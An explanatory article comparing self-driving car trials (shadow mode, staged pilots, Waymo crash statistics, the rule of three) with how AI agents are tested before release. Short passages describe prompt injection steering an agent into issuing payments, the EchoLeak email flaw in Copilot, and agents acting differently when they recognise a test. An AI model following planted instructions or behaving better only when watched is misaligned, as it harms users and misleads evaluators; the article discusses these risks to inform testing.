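# Shadow Mode, Disengagement Reports and Geofenced Pilots: Applying Self-Driving Car Trials to AI Agents

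## How self-driving cars and AI agents move from simulation to real use

Developers test self-driving cars on public roads, where a failed test can injure people who never agreed to take part. Over the past decade or so, developers and regulators have found some ways to limit and measure that risk. Engineers run new software without letting it control the car. For years, companies in California reported each time a human took over the driving. Trials start within a limited area and expand from there. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on computers as well as write answers, now raise a similar problem, because an agent under test can send a real email or delete a real file. Both technologies reach ordinary use through a series of tests that are broadly similar but rather different in detail.

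### Who drives, and who is the fallback

The common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The standard defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. It divides that task into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears in them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, and it excludes choosing the destination.

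SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by who drives and who is the fallback when something fails or conditions change. At Levels 0 to 2 the human drives throughout, with momentary help at Level 0, help with either steering or speed at Level 1, and help with both at Level 2. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the system drives and is also its own fallback. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes this level as "system drives, you ride." A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and hours for which its maker designed it), while a Level 5 system has no such limit.

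A Level 4 car is its own fallback, which means that when it cannot or should not go on, it can bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. The levels describe a car's design, not its stage of testing, so a car built for Level 4 keeps that label even while a trained test driver sits behind the wheel to watch the system and take over when needed.

### The order of tests for cars

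Developers usually begin in simulation, where the software drives a virtual car, and then move to a closed track, where a real car meets staged hazards. In shadow mode, the software runs on real roads while a human drives. Engineers record its decisions, but those decisions don't control the car. Next, the software drives on public roads with a test driver aboard. Driverless testing follows, and then commercial service.

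Regulators have written parts of this order into law. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must prove their designs through "simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials" and show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The listed test methods do not include shadow mode. California is stricter about sequence, requiring manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

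In practice, a company may repeat earlier stages when it enters a new area or changes vehicles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, opened its early rider programme near Phoenix in 2017 and offered fully driverless public rides there in 2020. To expand to downtown Phoenix, it planned to go back a step and carry employees first, with specialists at the wheel, followed by selected members of the public (Waymo, 2022). In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo called the move to driverless operation routine and described checking each new city against a proven baseline, then adjusting the software for local differences. For its next four cities, it planned to offer driverless rides to employees before the public (Waymo, 2026). When it introduced a new vehicle model, it went back further, to driving with a specialist present, which Quartz (2026) described as validation before driverless operation on a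 new platform.

### What an AI agent is, and how developers test one

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in web forms. A tool call is one request by the agent to use a tool, together with the result. A shop's agent might call one tool to look up an order, read the record, and then call another to issue a refund. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a cycle of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. They contrast this with models that answer a single prompt without holding persistent goals or acting on outside systems. They also note that an agent's minor early error can cascade into actions with large consequences. Some of those consequences are side effects, which in testing means changes that an agent's action makes outside the test, such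 as a sent email or a deleted record.

Agents go through stages that roughly match those for cars. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A sandbox is a sealed-off copy of a computer or website where tool calls really run, but their effects should stay inside it. Replay gives a new agent the recorded inputs of an earlier system or a human worker to see what the new agent would have done. After that, the developer's own staff use the agent for real work, then selected customers get access, and finally everyone does.

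| Cars | AI agents | What the system's actions can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Benchmark | Virtual roads; test files |
| Closed track | Sandbox | Staged hazards on private ground; made-up accounts |
| Shadow mode | Replay | Nothing, since engineers only record the decisions |
| Public roads with a test driver | Internal use | Other road users; the developer's own accounts and whoever they connect to |
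| Driverless testing | Limited release | Other road users, with nobody at the wheel; selected customers and their contacts |
| Commercial service | General release | Anyone in the service area; anyone the agent can reach |

No permit system like California's requires agent developers to follow this order, and they often overlap stages or skip one. Qi and colleagues advise which measurements developers should use to decide on a release in each setting, but developers can ignore the researchers' advice.

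The match is loosest in the fourth row. A test driver's only job is to watch, whereas an employee who hands an agent a task often does so to stop watching. Qi and colleagues observe that human oversight of agents is increasingly "intermittent rather than continuous". Internal use can therefore resemble driverless testing more than its place in the table suggests.

### Live tests and why both fields need them

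A live test is any test in which the system's actions can reach real people, property or systems, intentionally or not. The last three rows of the table are live tests. Shadow mode and replay are not, because nobody carries out the system's decisions. A sandbox is not meant to be a live test, but it becomes one if its builders overlook a connection to the outside. This happened in 2026, when several agents under test reached real companies' systems.

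It would be better to avoid live tests altogether, but simulation can replace only some of them. In simulation, developers can rerun a near-collision or a downpour as often as they like without anyone getting hurt. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes setups in which a virtual twin of a car faces emergency braking while the physical car drives normally. It also reports that performance can drop by up to 20% when software moves from CARLA, an open-source simulator popular with academics, to real driving. The gap is 5 to 10% for one of the photorealistic commercial simulators.

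Those figures measure how faithfully a simulator copies what it contains. Better rendering and sensor models make the copy more accurate, but they help much less with situations that nobody thought to simulate. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser at NHTSA, describes a 2023 crash in which a robotaxi from the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it had rejected laser readings that located the bus correctly. Articulated buses are not unusual, and the crash would have been fairly easy to simulate if somebody had thought of it.

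Developers can build simulations from real recordings, and Humnabadkar and colleagues list several tools that reconstruct whole scenes from sensor data. This helps, but a recording exists only because a car was on that street that day, so the method still depends on real driving to capture unexpected events. Agent simulations seem to have a similar limit, since a sandbox contains only the websites, accounts and error messages its builders knew about.

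### Two cases through the stages

Suppose a crew digs up half a street overnight without putting up a warning sign. The car's map still shows two open lanes, and a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. In simulation, engineers can run this scene thousands of times, with the cones closer together or the worker half hidden, but only if someone thought to include it. On a test track, they can check whether the cameras pick up a hand signal in low sun, but the worker is played by a colleague following a script. In shadow mode, the software runs while a human drives on real roads, so engineers begin to collect layouts they had not imagined. But if the software would have stopped where the human drove on, they can't learn whether the worker would have waved again or how long the car would have sat there.

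With a test driver aboard, the system's choices affect what happens around the car, and the crew reacts to what the car does. A careful test driver rightly takes over early, so nobody sees whether the car would have recovered on its own. Driverless testing removes that help and shows how well the car's fallback works. A stop that is safe for the passengers may still obstruct traffic. IEEE Spectrum describes halted robotaxis blocking roads and intersections, sometimes for hours, and a cluster of 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre.

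Commercial service involves more driving, which reveals failures that every earlier stage missed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, put the total at more than a dozen incidents and reported that Waymo had paused its freeway service. These roadworks had signs and the road authorities had planned them in advance, so they should have been easier to handle than the invented ones above. A month earlier, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company had disclosed a separate fault that could make its cars slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Neither recall shows that the earlier stages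 are useless, because recalls cover only the faults that those stages missed, and there is no matching public count of the faults that engineers caught in simulation or on a track.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent to cancel an order because they picked the wrong size. The customer has two open orders, and the warehouse has already packed one of them. A benchmark can quickly check whether the agent cancelled the right order, and it can score every model the same way, but its author has to decide beforehand what counts as right. In a sandbox copy of the shop's systems, engineers can see every tool call and might discover that the agent cancels both orders when its first attempt returns an error. But if the sandbox doesn't include discounts, they won't discover that a real cancellation also voids the customer's discount.

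Replay uses real messages, with their typos and missing order numbers, and the decisions of the staff who handled them. A good agent would probably ask which order the customer meant, but if the human clerk guessed, the record doesn't include the customer's answer. Internal use fills this gap with live conversation and adds real refunds, although employees know how the agent works and tend to forgive its mistakes. In a limited release, the customers are strangers, and some of them want an exchange rather than a refund. If the agent misunderstands, the shop can return the money or place the order again, but it can't unsend an email that told a supplier to stop the shipment.

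General release also brings people who want to cheat. Qi and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with a refund tool issue a payment. Developers attack their own agents in a sandbox before release, but, as with simulation, they test only what they can think of.

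### Four differences between cars and agents

When a self-driving car makes a mistake, it affects people within a few metres, so restricting the car to a mapped area limits who can be harmed. An AI agent can act on any system that its tools and passwords open, and two accounts side by side on its screen may belong to people on different continents. Outsiders can also reach an agent from a distance. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a specially written email from a stranger could expose private data without the user clicking anything.

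Developers can run many copies of one model at once. This is partly true of cars too. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the Waymo recall, lists 3,871 vehicles as potentially affected by one software fault, and five entries into construction zones in a single day look like the same mistake repeated. But each car has to be built, and it drives one trip at a time. A developer can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes, all with the same blind spot, and they may cause harm before anyone reads the first complaint.

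Unlike driving, the work given to AI agents has no fixed list of tasks. SAE International could divide driving into six parts, and a mile driven in one city is at least roughly comparable to a mile driven in another. Qi and colleagues define agentic AI in terms of pursuing objectives over many steps and affecting external systems through tools, which covers cancelling an order, rewriting a payroll program and booking a flight. Testers who have watched an agent cancel a thousand orders have learned little about how it would rewrite a payroll program, and there is no obvious unit for adding the two tasks together.

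The last difference, which has no good counterpart in driving, is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Agents work by reading, and test environments contain many textual clues, such as a customer called Test User, an inbox with only three emails, or an order number ending in a row of zeros. Researchers have measured how often models notice they are being tested. A driving system may also handle artificial scenes worse than real ones, but engineers have little reason to suspect that it drives more carefully because it recognises a simulation. They do have to consider this possibility with an agent, so a clean record in the sandbox may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

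## How much driving or agent work a trial must observe

Even if an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, a clean record means little when the test was short. Similarly, a month of commuting without a crash is weak evidence that someone drives safely, because most bad drivers would also get through the month without one. How much a clean record shows depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven or agent sessions run.

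### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial, which could be a mile or a session, has the same small chance *p* of producing a bad event, and that no trial affects another. The chance that one trial passes cleanly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* trials all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and they treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence:

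(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

The result is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far below it. The bound rises quickly once something goes wrong, to about 4.7/*n* with one event in *n* trials and about 6.3/*n* with two.

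*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the same equation to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

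That calculation assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for milder outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock give rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At those rates, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to test the injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash would be enough to test the crash rate.

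If a car completes a stage of 50,000 miles, the distance in California's permit rules, without a crash, the ceiling is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the US average at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, counting only police-reported crashes. The car could therefore still crash 18 times as often as the average vehicle. A car ten times worse than average would have roughly a one in five chance of completing the stage without a crash. For deaths, the ceiling is about 5,500 times the human rate.

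A stage of only 50,000 miles can still catch gross faults. Engineers will see an error about fifty times if it occurs once every thousand miles. But that distance is too short to distinguish a good driver from a mediocre one.

### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock thought no company could drive enough miles before release, and companies have reached that mileage only afterwards. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road.

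By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance at the average local crash rate. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

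| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The reduction is smallest for crashes in which the self-driving car is hit from behind, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

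Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and found the largest reduction at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so early luck is unlikely to explain it.

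Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, so their study is an outside check on Waymo. They started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and they excluded about a quarter of those because they had happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied widely by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco,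 but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS could do this only for Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo's competitors don't volunteer it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that without mileage, a count of incidents can't separate how well a system behaves from how widely its owner has deployed it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

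### Which humans to compare with

The reported reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate is similar in its two largest markets, at 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reductions are 71% and 90%. Waymo's San Francisco rate would be a 66% reduction from the Phoenix benchmark.

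Waymo's benchmarks differ so much because it takes crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary from place to place. But this correction does not explain the whole result, because the reductions in airbag deployments and serious injuries are at least as large, and the benchmarks for those don't use it.

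The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk or while looking at their phones, so a critic could reasonably ask for a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are fair, but "safer than the average of all driving" is a weaker claim than "safer than a careful driver". Insurance data help a little. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

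The main remaining dispute is about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone could judge its fatality rate. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, The Argument's reply to a sceptical Bloomberg article, says that researchers normally study a more common outcome when one is extremely rare, and that the injury and airbag data are already decisive.

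The rule of three supports Koopman on the narrow point. In early 2026, The Argument counted two fatal crashes with a Waymo present, though it wasn't clear that the Waymo had contributed to either. If there have been no more since, the upper bound over 271 million miles is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The Argument calculates that a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, or 1.8 times per 100 million. So we can't rule out from deaths alone that Waymo is somewhat worse. But it would be strange for a car to have 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death and still kill more people. The inference is weaker for freeways, because speeds are higher there and Waymo's comparison leaves them out.

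Mixing units can exaggerate risk. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The Argument found that the Bloomberg article compared deaths per mile for human drivers with fatal crashes per vehicle for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse than it is.

Some critics suspect that Waymo's injury figures look better because its cars travel empty between rides. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions. That doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the human drivers in it had the same weather, but the results don't show how the cars would do in snow.

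### Faster routes to evidence

A developer who can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles can count milder events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators aboard. It counts both real collisions and simulated ones, where engineers concluded that the car would have hit something if the operator had not taken over. Waymo judged the mileage sufficient to detect moderate-to-large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes, but not in the two most severe.

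Near misses are a useful proxy for harm only if the two rise and fall together. A car that brakes hard at every plastic bag may keep well clear of whatever is in front but repeatedly surprise the drivers behind. The count also depends on how a near miss is defined. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) counts a risky event whenever another road user is within ten feet and getting closer, which presumably also happens in a slow traffic queue.

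Arief and colleagues mainly propose choosing road-test conditions instead of testing in whatever conditions arise. They sorted recorded human driving into 16 groups of routes and 8 times of day. Their method picks the combination expected to be most informative among those with acceptable estimated risk, and it admits riskier combinations as the estimates improve. In a numerical experiment, it reached the required accuracy after 100 simulated deployments, while random choice needed 564. They warn of "local confidence", in which testers become sure about the conditions they picked and wrongly extend that confidence to the rest.

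Developers can estimate crash rates from fewer simulated miles by making dangerous situations far more common than they are on real roads and then correcting for it, which statisticians call importance sampling. For example, if another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, engineers might simulate it once every 10 miles. The car would then meet 100,000 cut-ins in a million simulated miles. If it crashed 50 times, each crash would count as a thousandth of a crash, because the cut-ins were a thousand times too frequent. The estimate would be 0.05 crashes per million miles, or 5 per 100 million. Seeing 50 such crashes at the natural frequency would take a billion simulated miles.

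*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for outside assessors based on this principle, combined with a separate test of basic skills similar to a driving licence exam. One reason for combining them is that, according to a study the paper cites, over 90% of crashes with autonomous vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up only of unusual hazards would miss the conditions in which most crashes happen.

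*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* uses even less testing, converting passes and failures on 118 selected test cases into an accident rate. Each case lasts 15 seconds, so at 30 miles an hour the whole set would cover less than 15 miles. The accident rate therefore depends almost entirely on the weights that connect those cases to real driving. Importance sampling in general depends on its weights in the same way. If dangerous cut-ins really happen every 5,000 miles, the estimate above is half what it should be, and a hazard that nobody put into the simulation gets no weight.

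### The same sums for AI agents

Agents build up exposure much faster than cars. A developer with many customers might observe a million sessions in days. If none of them contains a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3 per million by the rule of three. If the agent then runs 100 million sessions, that limit still allows 300 serious errors.

Serious errors are also harder to detect in agent sessions than in driving. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a driver who complains. When the shop's agent from the earlier example cancels an order and voids a discount, the customer may not notice for weeks. If reviewers would catch only half of the serious errors, a million sessions in which they found none give a ceiling of 6 serious errors per million.

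The faster methods also work reasonably well for agents. If a permission check blocks a refund that the agent tried to send to the wrong customer, developers can count it as a near miss. They can also fill a test with customers who have two open orders, then weight the results by how often such customers appear in the shop's records. The rule of three still limits these tests. In replay, for example, the number of recorded cases sets the smallest error rate that developers can detect.

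The rule also needs every session to carry the same risk, independently of the others. Agents break that assumption in several ways.

Copies of an agent share faults, so their sessions are not independent. Suppose the million sessions come from 1,000 shops, with 1,000 sessions each, and errors depend partly on how each shop has set up its software. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per cluster and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. If ρ is only 0.1, the million sessions are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 3 per million to about 300 per million.

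Some triggers affect every shop at once, such as a payment company redesigning its website overnight. For those, the number of days observed matters far more than the number of sessions. After a month without a mass failure, the ceiling on the rate of such failures is 3 in 30, or one bad day in ten, and running more copies of the agent during that month would not lower it.

Updates are another difficulty. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each, and relies on a separate review to decide whether a new version is safe to release. Pooled miles can show whether the service as a whole has been safe, but they are much weaker evidence about the newest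 version. An agent developer who releases a new version every week, and sees 100,000 sessions a week, can never bring the upper bound on any one version's failure rate below 30 per million, however many years the clean record goes back. The developer can count earlier versions' sessions only by arguing that the change was too small to matter, and small changes to a language model's instructions can have effects that are hard to predict.

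Users also change what they ask for. If 1% of the sessions in a trial involve refunds, a million clean sessions contain only 10,000 refunds, and the ceiling on their failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If refunds then grow to 20% of the agent's work, 100 million sessions would include 20 million refunds, and up to 6,000 could go wrong without contradicting the trial. Developers can partly correct for this by counting each kind of task separately, much as Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the districts where it drives, but separate counts don't help with tasks that no one attempted during the trial.

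Attackers make the calculation least reliable, because they look for the rare case on purpose. If one wording in a million makes the agent pay out money it shouldn't, ordinary customers will stumble on it about once in a million sessions. An attacker who finds it will use it every time and may share it with others, so the rate a developer measured among honest customers doesn't predict the losses. Cars meet hostile people too. In Waymo's 2020 data, the only simulated crash in which its car ran into the back of another vehicle began when someone cut in and braked at once, apparently to provoke it. But that person had to be on the road and could bother only one car at a time. For attacks on agents, recording how much effort skilled testers spent and whether they succeeded is more informative than counting clean sessions.

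### What to count

Agent work has no agreed unit equivalent to the mile in driving, so developers have to choose what to count. For example, a hypothetical trial might run a million sessions without a serious error. Each session lasts three minutes and contains 20 tool calls, and 3% of sessions include one irreversible action.

| Unit | Amount in the trial | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 20 million | 0.15 per million |
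| Session | 1 million | 3 per million |
| Hour of agent work | 50,000 | 60 per million |
| Irreversible action | 30,000 | 100 per million |

All four rows describe the same trial, so a developer who wants an impressive number will quote the first. Tool calls are also the easiest unit to inflate, because an agent that looks up the same order five times adds five harmless calls. The calls are far from independent, since a misunderstanding at the start of a session affects every call after it. Hours help in planning how many reviewers to hire, but a faster model does more in an hour, so mistakes per hour can rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes per task.

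Sessions, or completed tasks, are the best unit for comparing an agent with the employee who used to do the work, if the shop knows how often its employees made the same mistake. Many shops probably don't, which leaves them without a human benchmark for the agent.

Serious harm seems best measured per irreversible action, because most of the damage that worries people comes from these actions and the rate doesn't fall when the agent simply reads more records. Developers should count each type of action separately. If an agent sends 29,000 confirmation emails and makes 1,000 bank transfers without causing serious harm, the ceiling on its rate of serious harm for transfers is still 3 in 1,000. Counting irreversible actions misses harm from omissions, such as failing to pass on a customer's warning about a dangerous product, so developers would also need to count errors per session.

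## Shadow mode in cars

In shadow mode, new software receives live sensor data while a human drives, but the car never acts on the software's decisions, so developers can collect a lot of driving data without endangering anyone. In a letter for 2017 that Automotive Testing Technology International published, Tesla, the best-known user of shadow mode, told California's regulator that it could draw on billions of miles from its customers' cars. None of those miles can be used in the rule of three, because the software never had control and so could not have crashed.

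### What counts as shadow mode

Despite the similar name, shadow mode is very different from the supervised public testing that DeKort (2019) criticised in *End Public ‘Shadow’ Driving!*. In those tests, a person in the driver's seat lets go of the wheel and hands control to the system. The system's mistakes move the car, and safety depends on the person reacting in time. In shadow mode, the person is already driving and never has to take over from the system.

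Plain data logging also leaves the human in control, but no new software makes driving decisions. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, for example, describes vehicles that capture camera and sensor data for training. A log records what was on the road, and shadow mode also records what the software would have done. The same equipment can do both. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a setting that electronically separates the software from the steering and brakes but leaves the sensors and computers on. Engineers can use it to record data or run the driving software in "ghost mode", another name for shadow mode.

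Replay means running the software later on recorded drives in a data centre, as often as engineers like and with each new version. Shadow mode runs the software once, in real time, on the car's own computer, so developers can check whether it keeps up on the real hardware and search far more driving than would be practical to upload.

Shadow mode and simple replay are both open-loop tests, meaning the system's choices do not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test they do, so if the software steers left, the next image comes from further left, and the driver behind may brake.

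### From sensor data to an uploaded clip

In each cycle, the software uses live data from the cameras and other sensors to identify lanes, vehicles and signs, then plans a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Normally, a controller turns that plan into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. In shadow mode, the plan has no effect on the car, and the computer compares it with what the driver did.

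Tesla's 2016 blog post *Upgrading Autopilot* described this comparison for automatic braking. The car's computer would "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action" and upload the result. The 2017 letter added a comparison with Autopilot, the driver-assistance system customers were already using.

A car can't upload everything its cameras record, so developers need triggers, which are rules for choosing the few seconds worth keeping. The simplest trigger is a large difference between the plan and the driver's actions, such as hard braking in only one of them. Tesla has also designed triggers that look for a particular kind of scene, whatever the driver does. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019 and received in 2025, explains how they work.

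Engineers begin with something the driving network handles badly, such as the exit of a tunnel. They train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to the cars wirelessly. The classifier uses intermediate results from the network that already runs in the car, so it needs little extra computing. If it scores a scene above a threshold, the car keeps the images, along with details such as speed and steering angle, and sends them to a server. Engineers can add conditions, such as the car's location or whether the driver has just switched off an autonomous feature, and they can limit collection to once every 30 minutes. People then review and label the clips, and engineers retrain the network on them and send the new version to the cars, which do not learn individually from their own drives.

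### How much of Tesla's account outsiders can check

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in October 2016 that every new Tesla would have self-driving hardware. Chapman reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (2016) that running the software in shadow mode would show Tesla which accidents the software might have prevented and which it might have caused. A year later, an owner gained access to the data leaving his Model S, and members of an owners' forum said the latest software had increased the amount. Tesla then said it had begun capturing short video clips, according to CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Autopilot Software Update Increases Shadow Mode Data Collection* (2017). The owner's discovery is the closest thing to an independent check, but it covers only the uploads, not any comparison between the software and the driver.

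In 2019, Musk said that the network was watching and learning whether Autopilot was on or off. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video Is Live* (2019) says its reporter had been asking experts how much Tesla used shadow mode and had found nobody who knew. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave more detail in a 2021 conference talk. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports 221 hand-written triggers and a dataset of one million ten-second videos, which had been through seven rounds of shadow mode. Shapiro, in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, gives the same number of videos. But both accounts repeat what Tesla said on stage, and Shapiro was writing for NVIDIA, which made the supercomputer's chips.

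There is good evidence that Tesla's cars send back selected clips. The patent shows that Tesla had a detailed design for choosing them, though it may not have used it. Tesla's own statements are the only evidence for the scale. Musk's original promise has the least support, because the later accounts describe training data and don't count the accidents the software would have avoided or caused. California's reports don't provide that count either. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles on the state's public roads for 2017, and Electrek, writing about a later letter, noted that the company did not have to report its shadow-mode miles to the state.

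Some academic researchers have tried to use shadow mode to validate safety, calling it "silent testing". *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), a doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, proposes it because people doubt the results of both road tests and simulations despite the enormous effort put into them. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) develops the idea into a safety assessment made during the drive. Validating safety this way is more ambitious than collecting training clips, since it requires a way to judge what would have happened if the software had been driving.

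### The recorded road follows the human

Suppose a truck has broken down in the right-hand lane of a highway. A car approaches it at 25 metres a second (56 miles an hour), with a human driving and new software in shadow mode. The human starts to change lanes 100 metres before the truck. The change takes three seconds and 75 metres, so the car is in the next lane with 25 metres to spare. For those three seconds, the software's plan is to stay in the right-hand lane. Afterwards, the human drives straight on, and the software's plan is also to go straight.

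If the software makes ten plans a second, five minutes of driving gives engineers 3,000 plans to compare with what the human did. If 30 of them differ, the software matched the human 99% of the time.

Suppose the software would have started the lane change 25 metres from the truck. It would have had one second for a manoeuvre that takes three, and the car would have been about a third of the way across when it hit the truck. Even if the car had braked hard, slowing by 8 metres a second every second, it would still have hit the truck at 15 metres a second, or 34 miles an hour.

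The recording contains no crash, and the engineers can't tell from it whether the software would have moved over at 75 metres and got past the truck, or at 25 metres and crashed. As the human steered left, each new plan started from a position that the software would not have chosen, and by the time the car was 25 metres from the truck, it was in another lane. A good trigger would upload those three seconds, and anyone who watched them would worry. But to learn whether the software would have crashed, the engineers would have to run a simulation, as Waymo did when its operators took over from the software.

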